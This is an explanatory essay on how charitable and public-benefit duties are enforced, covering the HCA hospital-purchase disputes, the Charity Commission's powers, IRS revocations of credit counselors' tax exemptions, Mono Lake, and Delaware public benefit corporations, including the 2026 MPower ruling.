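Health Midwest, a Kansas City nonprofit that lacked the money to maintain and expand its nine hospitals, agreed in 2002 to sell them for $1.125 billion to HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States. The Kansas attorney general challenged the sale and the plan to give the proceeds to a single Missouri foundation, according to *Health Midwest v. Kline*. Under settlements with the attorneys general of Kansas and Missouri, 80% of the proceeds went to a new foundation in Missouri and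 20% to one in Kansas.

HCA promised to spend or commit $450 million on capital improvements over five years, to report its spending each year, and to pay any shortfall to the seller. In 2009 the Missouri foundation sued, arguing that HCA could not count two new suburban hospitals toward the total because it had promised to improve the hospitals it had bought.

HCA replied that the foundation had no standing because it had taken on Health Midwest's obligations under the sale agreement but not its rights. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017), because HCA had signed a later agreement that made the foundation a party and let each party enforce the sale terms. Without that later agreement, HCA's argument would have been much stronger.

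The trial judge had awarded the foundation $433.7 million. Of this, $239.4 million was the shortfall in capital spending, $167.1 million was interest on it, and $27.2 million covered legal fees and costs, with interest. KCUR (2016) reported that he also found HCA had broken its commitments on charitable contributions, but the shortfall he awarded was for capital spending. The appeal court cut the total to $188 million because it found that the new hospitals partly met HCA's promise, according to KCUR's *Appeals Court Cuts Award To Health Care Foundation From $434M To $188M* (2017).

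Even the reduced award is very large compared with what plaintiffs usually win over a charity's mission. The foundation succeeded because the promise specified an amount, a deadline, a duty to report and a recipient for any shortfall. The two sides still argued for more than seven years over what counted as spending. Patients in the older hospitals did not get the improvements on time, and the award went to the foundation, which makes grants.

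### Mission Hospital: a promise to keep services

HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in western North Carolina, in 2019. The $1.5 billion it paid funded a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. HCA made a vaguer promise in this deal, agreeing that for ten years it would "not discontinue the provision of" certain services at Mission Hospital in Asheville, including emergency and cancer care.

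Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, had told HCA during the negotiations that his board cared about two things: the size of the foundation and keeping the hospital's existing services for at least ten years. The emails appear in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). Paulus wanted the agreement to describe the protected services in general terms, but HCA insisted on a literal list. He gave in, calling this "incredibly painful" and writing that the two sides had to trust each other. The attorney general reviewed the deal and demanded several changes, but none to the promise about services.

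In December 2023 the AG's office sued HCA on Dogwood's behalf. Under the agreement, Dogwood may enforce the promise, and the AG may do so if Dogwood does not act within 40 days of a warning. The lawsuit alleges that the hospital has too few emergency department staff to meet patients' needs, has no cancer specialists to monitor patients' first chemotherapy treatments, and has stopped treating adults with complex blood cancers. Federal inspectors had found that conditions in the emergency department put patients in "immediate jeopardy". HCA denies the allegations.

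The case depends largely on what "discontinue" means. Attorney General Jeff Jackson argues that HCA must keep the listed services at or above their level before the sale, and that a service can become so poor that HCA has in effect discontinued it. HCA says it promised only not to eliminate a service completely. In July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled that both readings were reasonable and left the question for trial.

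Earp did agree with Jackson about the word "provision". HCA had argued that it only had to supply space, equipment and staff, and that independent doctors could decide whether to treat anyone. Earp held that HCA must make the services themselves available to patients. She also refused to exclude the state's medical expert, according to WFDD's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026).

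The AG's own files may weaken his case at trial. While the office was reviewing the sale, one of its lawyers told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she added, referring to the purchase agreement. HCA argues that the AG knew the agreement didn't say this, let the sale go ahead, and cannot now claim that it does. Earp declined to decide the point before trial because it was unclear whether the AG had shared the lawyer's view or HCA had relied on it. But she held that HCA could raise this defense, since the AG was enforcing a contract and not using a governmental power. An AG who notices an ambiguity during a review should therefore have the buyer remove it before approving the deal.

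An independent monitor has also found that HCA may be violating the agreement, and Jackson agrees, according to Carolina Public Press' *Mission Hospital plan of correction*. After Earp's ruling, the court had not yet set a trial date, McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported. In October 2026 HCA disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase* (2026). State Senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws". The ten-year promise expires in early 2029, so the case could last for much of the remaining time.

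### Is the money a good substitute for the mission?

Dogwood received its money when the sale closed, as Mission's board wanted. Nearly eight years later, the state is still in court over the board's other aim, protecting the charity's mission. Regulators find it easier to protect a charity's money than its mission because they can value the assets, transfer the proceeds and finish the job. Protecting the mission requires someone to keep checking what the new owner does for as long as the promise lasts.

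Defenders of conversions argue that the money may serve the public better than the old charity did. A nonprofit insurer that sells policies at market prices can be hard to distinguish from its competitors, while a foundation can spend everything on people who cannot afford insurance. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* reports that foundations formed from health plans give away about $450 million a year, and it credits the two in California with changing the lives of people in need. Federal law generally requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, a foundation with the $1.37 billion that WellPoint offered for CareFirst would have distributed almost $70 million a year, at a time when CareFirst itself was withdrawing from public programs.

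A sale can also bring in money that a nonprofit cannot raise, because nonprofits cannot sell shares. A foundation with a billion dollars might well do more for health in Kansas City than Health Midwest could have with nine deteriorating hospitals.

This is a strong argument when other organizations can do the charity's work. If a health insurer becomes a for-profit company, its customers may be able to buy similar coverage elsewhere, and a foundation can help those who can't. The argument is much weaker for Mission, the dominant hospital system in its region. Dogwood can pay for clinics and public health programs, but it cannot decide how many nurses work in Mission's emergency department, and a patient with a serious injury may have no other hospital nearby.

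A charity can try to keep its money and its mission by retaining control of the for-profit company, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in its 2025 recapitalization. Blue Cross of California had a similar arrangement while it owned most of WellPoint, but state regulators did not think it was enough.

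## Agencies that turn a broad duty into rules: charity regulators, tax authorities and public trusts

Regulators in the conversion cases judged one deal at a time, but other agencies supervise a broad duty continuously. They write rules about what the duty requires, check compliance, and can revise rules that work badly. They can also act without waiting for a plaintiff with standing to sue. England and Wales have such an agency for charities. In the United States, the federal tax authority does part of the same job, and a California water board has supervised the protection of a lake in this way for decades.

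### The Charity Commission's powers

The Charity Commission for England and Wales is a government department that answers to Parliament, not to a minister. It decides which organizations are charities, partly by judging whether their purposes benefit the public. It received 11,759 applications and registered 4,650 charities in the year to March 2026, according to its *Casework and registrations data* (2026). It can also let trustees amend a charity's purposes, whereas American trustees often need a court's approval to do so.

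The Charity Commission's strongest powers depend on a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation under the Charities Act 2011. The Act lets the Commission intervene over "misconduct" or "mismanagement" but defines neither word, so the Commission defined them itself in *Statutory inquiries into charities*. Misconduct includes anything a person knew, or ought to have known, was criminal, unlawful or improper. Mismanagement includes anything that may lead to misuse of a charity's resources or put the people it helps at risk.

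During an inquiry, the Commission can freeze a charity's bank account, suspend a trustee for up to two years, or appoint an interim manager to run the charity. It does not have to warn the trustees first. If there is doubt about whether trustees have done their duty, the Commission expects them to show that they have, which is close to the reverse of the American business judgment rule.

Under section 79 of the *Charities Act 2011*, the Commission can permanently remove a trustee only if it finds misconduct or mismanagement and sees a need to protect the charity's property or make sure that it goes to the charity's purposes. The trustee must have been responsible for the wrong, contributed to it, or known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to oppose it. The Commission can still make the order if the trustee resigns after receiving notice, and the order disqualifies that person from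 running other charities.

The Commission uses these powers sparingly. In the year to March 2026 it opened 5,684 cases about possible problems in charities but only 69 statutory inquiries. It closed 68 inquiries that year and had 185 still open at the end. According to the Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), it issued 44 official warnings and disqualified 25 trustees. It had opened 112 inquiries the year before, but the law firm Stone King (2026) explains that this number was unusually high because some charities had repeatedly failed to file their accounts.

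Many of the inquiries in the annual report concern misused money. In one, a trustee of four charities for educating children in Ethiopia had moved more than £270,000 into his own bank account, and none of the four had done any charitable work. The Commission removed him and dissolved the charities. A charity's purpose mattered more in a case from Nottingham, where a trustee gave a sermon that the Commission considered inflammatory. It disqualified him for three years, partly because the sermon did not further the charity's purposes. He had also ignored earlier advice from the Commission, so purpose was not the only issue.

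The Commission's inquiries can be slow. It opened one into a large church, Mountain of Fire and Miracle Ministries International, in March 2018 and published its report in October 2025. The Commission also defers to trustees on much the same questions as American judges do. In December 2025 its chief executive said it was not the Commission's role to second-guess trustees who made hard financial decisions within the law.

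### What must a private school do for the poor?

Many private schools in England are charities, even though most families cannot afford their fees. The Charities Act 2006 required the Charity Commission to publish guidance on what public benefit requires, and required trustees to take it into account. In its 2008 guidance, the Commission wrote that a charity must not "unreasonably" restrict the opportunity to benefit by people's ability to pay, and must not exclude people in poverty. Harvie reports in *Feeling the benefit* that the Commission then reviewed 12 charities, and that two private schools failed.

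The Independent Schools Council, which represents private schools, asked for a court order against parts of the guidance. The Attorney General separately referred questions about an imaginary school, using a procedure the 2006 Act created. Three judges heard both cases together and published a single decision, which the Upper Tribunal (2011) summarized.

In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission*, the Upper Tribunal agreed with the Commission that a school that excludes the poor does not operate for the public benefit. The school must offer them more than a token benefit, and the tribunal rejected doing just enough "to cock a snook at the Charity Commission". But it held that once a school has passed that minimum, its trustees decide how much to provide and in what form, and neither the Commission nor a court can impose its own idea of what is reasonable.

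The decision does give trustees some guidance on what counts as public benefit. Scholarships for poor pupils count, as do partial scholarships for families who can pay some of the fees. Letting state school pupils use the school's swimming pool also counts because it helps to educate them, but opening its playing fields to the neighborhood does not, because that is not education. A school with luxurious facilities has to show a more substantial public benefit than one without.

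The judges were "sad" that they could not draw a clear line. A school with 800 pupils and one small bursary might well fall below the minimum, and a school with 50 full bursaries almost certainly would not, but the judges did not tell trustees where between those two the minimum lies. Education campaigners also argued to the judges that private schools damage social mobility and so do society more harm than good. The judges found the evidence insufficient and thought the issue needed "political resolution".

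In the Upper Tribunal's *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), the Commission asked to keep its guidance in force, with a court declaration explaining the errors. The judges refused. Trustees were legally required to take the guidance into account and to state in their annual reports whether they had done so, so they would have been reporting on their use of a text that a court had found partly wrong. The judges said they would quash the faulty parts unless the Commission promised within seven days to withdraw them. Civil Society's *Charity Commission will not appeal schools judgment* (2012) reported that the Commission withdrew them and did not appeal.

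Alice Holt, who defended the Commission's guidance as "our" guidance in *Passing the test* (2011), argued that the ruling broadly upheld the Commission's reading of the law. She was right about the exclusion of the poor, but the schools won on who decides how much they must do, the issue that affects their budgets most. The replacement rule, in the Charity Commission's *Public benefit rules for charities*, requires "more than minimal provision for the poor" if a charity charges more than they can afford. Several years of work by a specialist regulator had turned a very broad duty into a low minimum with wide discretion above it.

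### The IRS and its operational test

American charities have no national regulator like the Commission. The nearest equivalent is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which grants the status that exempts a charity from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. To keep that status, a charity must pass the operational test, which requires it to operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as education or the relief of poverty. Despite the word "exclusively," the regulations allow an insubstantial amount of other activity.

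The IRS's operational test is based on what a charity does, so an organization that runs like an ordinary business fails it even if its stated purpose is charitable. But the IRS does not hold a charity to its own particular purpose. Free clinics for the poor would have passed the test as easily as a hospital, so the board of Queen of Angels could have kept the charity's tax exemption while violating its articles.

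Until 1996, the IRS had little choice but to revoke a charity's exemption or do nothing. Congress then allowed it to tax insiders who take too much. Suppose a charity pays its founder $900,000 for work worth $500,000. The extra $400,000 is an excess benefit. The founder must return it and pay a 25% tax on it, or $100,000. A founder who does not return it in time owes a further 200%, or $800,000. Directors who knowingly approved the payment can owe up to $20,000 between them. These taxes punish the people responsible and leave the charity intact, but they don't apply to a board that neglects the mission without taking money.

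### Forty-one credit counselors

In the early 2000s the IRS applied the operational test to much of the credit counseling industry. Credit counseling agencies had won exemption as educational charities that taught people in debt to manage their money. Many had come to depend on debt management plans, under which a customer makes one monthly payment and the agency divides it among the creditors. The agency collected fees from the customer and "fair share" payments from the creditors. Charitable status also exempted it from a federal law on credit repair companies. The IRS's *Determination Letter 1033042* (2010) found that avoiding this law had been a substantial purpose of one organization.

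The IRS chose to audit 63 credit counseling agencies, which earned more than half the industry's revenue. The IRS (2006) announced that it had finished 41 of the audits by May 2006, and that every one had led to revocation, proposed revocation or another end to the agency's tax exemption. The Los Angeles Times' *Credit Counseling Firms Lose Tax-Exempt Status* reported that those 41 agencies earned more than 40% of the revenue in a $1 billion industry. The IRS commissioner, Mark Everson, said they had "poisoned an entire sector of the charitable community". American Banker's *The Crackdown On Credit Counseling* reported that the IRS audited another 111 agencies in fiscal year 2007.

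Complaints had prompted the campaign, so the IRS was probably looking at some of the worst agencies. But 40% of the revenue is too much to blame on a few bad firms.

The IRS's *Determination Letter 1142028* (2011) revoked one organization's tax exemption because debt management plans were its main activity, it depended on fees and creditors' payments, and it had little support from the public. An auditor can find all of that in the accounts, without measuring whether anyone learned to manage money. Congress had made the auditor's task easier in 2006 by adding specific criteria for credit counselors to the tax code. One limits creditors' payments for debt management plans to half of an agency's total revenue.

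Revocation did little for people who had already paid for bad advice. It ends an organization's tax benefits, but the organization can continue as a taxable business. The IRS does not return its assets to charity or replace its board. Those remedies belong mainly to the state attorney general and the state courts.

The IRS is also examining fewer exempt organizations. TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the IRS finished 15% fewer of these examinations in fiscal year 2025 than in 2021. Revocations fell too, mostly because of staffing changes and how the IRS divided its resources. Examinations did rise in fiscal year 2025. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) puts the increase at almost 13%, in a count that includes pension plans and tax-exempt bonds. The yearly changes the law firm lists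 imply that the 2025 total was still less than half the 2016 total.

### A trust for everyone

The public trust doctrine is a rule that government holds certain waters, and the land beneath them, for the use of the whole public. It has no settlor and no purpose clause. In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the Lake Michigan bed along Chicago's waterfront, and four years later it took the land back. The US Supreme Court upheld this in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), because a state could not give up control of a whole harbor it held in trust. Ryan's *The public trust doctrine, private water allocation, and Mono Lake* treats the case as the basis of the American common-law doctrine.

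The Illinois case was easy because the state had given nearly everything away. The decision did not settle how much harm a government may allow to waters it still controls.

### Mono Lake: from a vague duty to a number

Mono Lake is a large saltwater lake east of the Sierra Nevada in California. Its shrimp feed large numbers of birds, and gulls nest on its islands. In 1940 the state allowed Los Angeles to divert four of the five streams that feed the lake. Officials knew this would damage the lake but thought they had no power to refuse. The lake fell by 45 feet between 1941 and 1982, according to the State Water Board, which now regulates water rights in California. A third of the lake's surface dried up and one island became a peninsula, so predators could walk to the nests, as Quimbee's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* recounts.

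According to *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student named Tim Such was the first to suggest using the public trust doctrine in court, after reading an article by the law professor Joseph Sax. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and the Mono Lake Committee, a local campaign group, sued Los Angeles in 1979. The city replied that it had held valid water rights for almost forty years.

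The Supreme Court of California ruled against Los Angeles in *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983). It held that the public trust protects a lake from the diversion of its streams, and that the state must keep supervising water rights after granting them. Los Angeles therefore had no permanent right to harm Mono Lake. The court did not order the city to stop diverting water. Millions of people depended on diverted water, and the court accepted that the state might sometimes have to allow harm to a lake. But officials had to consider the harm and avoid it "whenever feasible", and nobody had done this for Mono Lake.

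The court also confirmed that any member of the public may sue over harm to the public trust. The patients of Queen of Angels almost certainly had no comparable right to sue.

"Whenever feasible" is about as vague as "for the public benefit". Heydinger lists the phrase among the difficulties of applying the doctrine, because the court did not explain how to weigh a lake's needs against a city's and left that to the State Water Board and the lower courts. In 1989 a trial court halted the diversions while the litigation continued. Los Angeles also faced legal pressure apart from the public trust, because other judges held that a much more specific state law required the city to leave enough water in the streams for fish.

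The State Water Board held a 43-day hearing with expert witnesses and cross-examination, according to its own presentation. In September 1994 it issued Decision 1631, which set a target of 6,392 feet above sea level for the lake's surface. At that height, water would cover much of the exposed lakebed, which was producing dust storms, and would keep predators away from the gulls. The board limited the city's diversions based on the lake's height and expected the lake to reach the target in about twenty years.

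Mono Lake has not reached its target level. On June 1, 2026, the surface was at 6,382.9 feet, a little over nine feet below the target, according to the Mono Lake Committee (2026). The lake has risen about 11 feet from its lowest level, slightly more than half the distance to the target.

Los Angeles has kept within its limits. Its Department of Water and Power took 15,900 acre-feet of water in the year to March 2026 and was allowed 16,000, according to Sierra Wave's *LADWP Announces Annual Mono Lake Level Reading* (2026). (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The department has cut its deliveries from the area by 85% since 1994. The weakness is in the rule, which sets the same 16,000 acre-foot limit at every lake level from 6,380 to 6,391 feet, so the lake can stay in that range for decades without the city breaking any rule.

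UCLA scientists told the board in March 2026 that the lake was unlikely to reach its target under the current limits. Their model suggests that the lake would be about four feet higher if the city had taken no water, James reported for the Los Angeles Times. It would still be about five feet below the target on that estimate. The Mono Lake Committee emphasizes in *April 1 Mono Lake level* (2026) that the diversions have had twice the effect of climate change.

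The board had prepared for failure by requiring a hearing if the lake was below 6,391 feet on September 28, 2020. This requirement is in the city's licenses, which LADWP (2026) quotes in a letter to the board. More than five years after that date, board members agreed that they needed a formal hearing in 2026, according to the Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board's March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026). The board also scheduled public workshops that year to collect new data, but stated in its notice of the workshops (2026) that it would make no decisions at them.

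Los Angeles and the campaigners agree on how high the lake is, and their staff read the gauge together in April 2026, but they disagree about who should give up water. Without a numerical rule, Los Angeles could plausibly have argued that an 85% cut was all that was feasible.

### Juliana: a trust too large for a court

Twenty-one young people used the same doctrine against the federal government in 2015. In *Juliana v. United States*, they argued that the government was a trustee of the environment and had violated its duty and their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan for cutting emissions.

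A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2020. The judges did not doubt that climate change was harming the plaintiffs, but the majority held that a court could not remedy the harm, as Goldberg Segalla's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Youth Climate Change Suit* explains. Judging a national climate plan would have required the court to make policy on energy, transport and much else, which the majority considered a job for Congress and the president. The plaintiffs amended their complaint and lost again, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

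The plaintiffs in the climate case failed on standing because they could not identify an order that a judge could both give and supervise, so the appeals court never decided whether the federal government holds the climate in trust. The plaintiffs at Mono Lake, by contrast, could point to one city, four streams and a board with the power to change a license.

### Experts, continuing control and numbers

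Expertise helped most at Mono Lake, where the dispute was largely about facts. Scientists could estimate how water levels would affect dust and birds, and the board could test their estimates in a long hearing. Expertise helped less in the schools case, because how much a rich school owes to poor children is a question of fairness. The Commission knew far more about charities than the judges did, but the judges saw no reason to prefer its answer to the trustees'.

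An agency with continuing control can correct its own mistakes. California's water board can still change a limit it set in 1994, whereas Judge Fried's role at Manhattan Eye ended with the litigation over the sale. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 also kept some oversight afterward. But this control does little good if the agency delays, as the water board did after 2020.

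The IRS and the water board also had something to measure, though it was a substitute for the public benefit itself. The IRS looked at where a credit counseling agency's money came from, and the water board chose the water level of Mono Lake. Such substitutes can mislead, since a credit counselor could meet the limit on creditors' payments and still give terrible advice. A mission to benefit humanity has no obvious equivalent of a lake's water level, so a regulator enforcing one would first have to choose a substitute and defend it against the developers it regulates.

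### Weak, captured or mistaken agencies

Agencies can run short of money. The Charity Commission spent about £33 million in 2025–26 to oversee charities with an income of £107 billion, or roughly three pence for every £100. Complaints are arriving faster than it can handle them, and its active cases about concerns rose from 1,367 in June 2025 to 1,833 in March 2026. The government has promised the Commission around 25% more money on average over three years, but funding can also easily fall, as it has at the IRS.

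Agencies can also become too close to the businesses they regulate, or to politicians. An official who decides what "public benefit" means can use that power to punish charities whose views the government dislikes. A minister appoints the Commission's chair. The current chair, Julia Unwin, warned in her foreword to the annual report that people who dislike a charity's work may try to use the regulator against it. Fox Rothschild links the recent rise in IRS examinations to the Trump administration's public promises to pursue tax-exempt groups.

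An agency may be wrong about the law, as California's water officials were in 1940 and the Charity Commission was in 2008. Courts corrected the California mistake after 43 years and the Commission's after three. The schools had an association that could pay for lawyers, and a strong reason to sue because the guidance threatened their charitable status. Mono Lake had no such association until campaigners formed one, decades after the diversions began. The organizations an agency regulates will probably object if it demands too much. If it demands too little, the people who lose are often scattered and may not know it, and outside the public trust doctrine they may have no right to sue.

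## Benefit corporations: a duty to balance, and few who can enforce it

Delaware has no agency that checks whether a public benefit corporation (PBC) benefits the public, and its PBC statute gives the attorney general no role. Enforcement is up to the stockholders, who may lose money whenever the company puts the public first. The form's early supporters worried less about enforcement than about directors who wanted to help the public but might hold back for fear that stockholders would sue them.

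### Craigslist and the duty to stockholders

*eBay v. Newmark*, a Delaware case from 2010, shows why they worried. Craigslist, a classified-ads website, charged for very few ads. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the stock and saw the site as a service to local communities. eBay owned about 28% and had launched a rival site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the stake of any stockholder who bought too many shares. They argued it would protect craigslist's culture from a future owner who cared only about profit.

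Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He admired the company's service to the community, but Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted eBay as a stockholder. He held that they therefore could not use the company's powers to protect its culture at eBay's expense.

The ruling did not make craigslist charge for its ads. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A board can still be generous to customers or workers if it thinks this will eventually benefit stockholders, and the business judgment rule makes it very hard for a stockholder to prove otherwise. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they openly put something else ahead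 of profit, and partly because Delaware judges review takeover defenses more closely than everyday decisions.

Directors have much less freedom when they sell control of a company, since its stockholders may not be around for any long-term payoff. The rule for sales comes from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and that judges generally examine whether they ran the sale reasonably. A board that accepts a lower price from a kinder buyer therefore risks losing in court.

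### What a PBC's directors must do

Delaware first allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's certificate must identify at least one "specific" public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or almost anything else, and it has no minimum size. MPower Financing, a PBC, exists to help international students pay for higher education in the United States, and anyone can check whether it still lends to them. But the word "specific" does little to stop a company from choosing a much broader benefit, as Anthropic did with "the long term benefit of humanity".

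Section 365 requires directors to balance the company's public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of other people the company affects, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. Suppose a student lender could cut its interest rates at a cost of $5 million a year in profit. Its directors could make the whole cut, half of it or none, and any of these might be a proper balance.

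The same section contains a safe harbor for directors. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if they have no personal stake in a decision, inform themselves before making it, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera call this a statutory business judgment rule. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Without that provision, many directors of young companies would have a conflict whenever profit competed with the public benefit, because they often own a good deal of stock.

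Another provision limits directors' personal liability. Delaware companies often have a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. At a PBC with such a clause, failing to balance counts as neither if the director had no conflict of interest. Directors without a conflict who neglect the mission entirely may therefore owe no damages. A company can set a stricter rule in its certificate, and it can also add duties of its own, as OpenAI Group PBC did for safety.

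### Who can sue

Under section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $5 billion, the plaintiffs would need $100 million of stock. If it were listed, they would need only $2 million, or 0.04%. The lower threshold is becoming more useful as more PBCs go public. Weil, a law firm, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

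Customers, workers and the general public cannot sue to enforce the duty to balance, because under section 365 directors do not owe them that duty. They keep their ordinary legal rights. A student whom MPower overcharged could sue for breach of contract, and an employee could sue over unpaid wages. But neither could sue on the ground that MPower's directors had given too much weight to profit.

Many other states based their laws on a Model Act from B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes benefit corporations. B Lab also certifies companies as "B Corps", a private label, not a legal form. The Model Act requires every benefit corporation to pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, in addition to any specific benefit it chooses. Under the text in Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model*, people can sue over a failure to pursue either kind of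 benefit only in a "benefit enforcement proceeding", and the company never owes damages for it.

The Model Act does not let outsiders bring this proceeding just because the company affects them. Penn State's *Benefit Corporations* explains that stockholders need 2% of the shares to bring it and that other people gain no new right to sue. States have adapted the details. In the District of Columbia, the company can bring the case itself, or a shareholder or director can bring it on the company's behalf. A director's right to sue could matter because directors hear about decisions before outsiders do and do not need a 2% stake.

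The argument for excluding everyone else is that their interests conflict. MPower's borrowers want low interest rates, while its own lenders want to be sure of repayment. Future applicants might prefer higher rates if these let MPower make more loans. If all of them could sue over how the company balances their interests, almost any decision could lead to a lawsuit, and investors might avoid benefit corporations.

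*To B or not to B* (2017), a law-school note, nevertheless argues that some outside stakeholders should have more rights than the Model Act gives them. A company can already extend the right to sue without giving it to everyone, because the Model Act lets it name additional plaintiffs in its articles. A student lender, for example, could name an association of international students. A Delaware founder could give a charity a similar right by giving it 2% of the stock, although later share issues might dilute the charity below the threshold for suing.

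### MPower's rescue

On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook became the first Delaware judge to decide what PBC directors owe stockholders in a sale of control, when he ruled on MPower's rescue financing. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes the case in detail.

MPower borrows money from banks and other lenders and lends it to students. By late 2024 it seemed to be heading toward profitability, but it was short of cash. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million on January 31, 2025, and an attempt to sell new shares had failed.

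Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help MPower, which already owed them about $109 million. They also owned 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its nine directors. The firms first offered $15 million, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to convert their debt into shares.

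The conversion price was the main problem for the other stockholders. The negotiated price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in July 2021. That was a very steep discount, even for a company about to break its debt agreements. At the old price, $109 million of debt would have bought about 7 million shares, and at the new price it would buy about 48 million. The two firms would end up with nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would shrink from 74.5% to about 15%.

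The board approved the outline of the deal on January 31, without the votes of Tilden Park's two directors, and remained free to look for other offers. In February it gave the decision to a special committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, told the adviser to look for deals that would dilute stockholders less, and set a mid-March deadline for bids. Another group of stockholders proposed an alternative. The plaintiffs later left important details of that proposal out of their complaint.

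In mid-March, investors holding more than half of MPower's stock objected in writing and demanded a vote. MPower's chief executive and its lawyers had also recommended one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote. Under the deal, MPower would borrow $28.125 million, and the two firms could choose seven directors, a majority of the board. MPower would also need the firms' consent to issue shares, borrow more, merge, or change its charter or management.

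In August 2025, stockholders who held about 30% of MPower sued. They needed only 2% to enforce the duty to balance. They alleged that the committee breached its duties by not searching hard enough for a better deal, and that the two firms aided the breach.

### Why the stockholders lost

Both sides agreed that the deal gave the lenders control, so the Revlon rule would have applied if MPower had been an ordinary company. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), Cook wrote that the answer for a PBC depends on whether Revlon is a standard of conduct, which requires directors to get the best price, or a standard of review, under which judges examine the decision more closely than usual.

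Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price. The statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, which they could not do if their main goal had to be maximizing the price. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the best-price rule would need some modification for a PBC.

Cook did not have to decide whether judges should still review such deals more closely, because the safe harbor was enough to end the case. A sale of control can tempt directors to protect their jobs or favor a friend, even when the charter names a public benefit. He suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside a "range of reasonableness", a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny".

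The stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee did not qualify for that protection. They had conceded that its members were disinterested. They had also conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which the business judgment rule requires to prove a committee uninformed. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing. MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the stockholders did not argue waste.

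Cook also considered whether the committee had informed itself well enough to pass the stricter test. He reasoned that because PBC directors must balance three interests, a plaintiff must allege that they failed to learn about all three. The stockholders had complained only about the search for other investors, which concerned their own financial interests. They also argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they raised this too late and gave no supporting facts.

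This part of the opinion is the most debatable. Read literally, it would protect a committee that knew everything about its students but never asked another investor for an offer, or one that informed itself about the price by hiring excellent bankers but never considered the students. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises PBCs, notes that directors might defend themselves by showing that they considered any one of the interests. Cooley (2026), another firm, warns boards not to rely on this, because a record that covers only the financial search could leave the safe harbor "exposed". Cooley's advice seems closer to the statute, since directors can hardly balance interests they know nothing about.

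The claim against the lenders also failed. The lenders could be liable for helping the directors breach a duty only if the directors had breached one, and directors within the safe harbor have by definition satisfied their duties. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not revise their complaint and refile it.

The stockholders might well have lost even if MPower had been an ordinary company. In 2025 Delaware expanded a separate safe harbor that covers many deals approved by disinterested directors. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee under that law. MPower's charter also excused directors from damages unless they acted in bad faith or disloyally. The case is therefore weak evidence that PBC status changes who wins, though what Cook wrote about PBCs is important.

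### What remains open

Cook ruled before any evidence came out, on a complaint with serious gaps, so a better-prepared plaintiff could get further. Gibson Dunn lists several questions he did not settle, including whether the two lenders had enough power to count as controlling stockholders, who can owe duties of their own. Another is whether directors lose their protection from damages for failing to balance only if there was a conflict of interest among those who made the decision, or if there was one anywhere on the board. MPower's defendants had not relied on that protection, so Cook raised the question in a footnote without answering it.

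The Court of Chancery is also a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree. No appeal was public as of early December 2026.

### Nobody sued for the students

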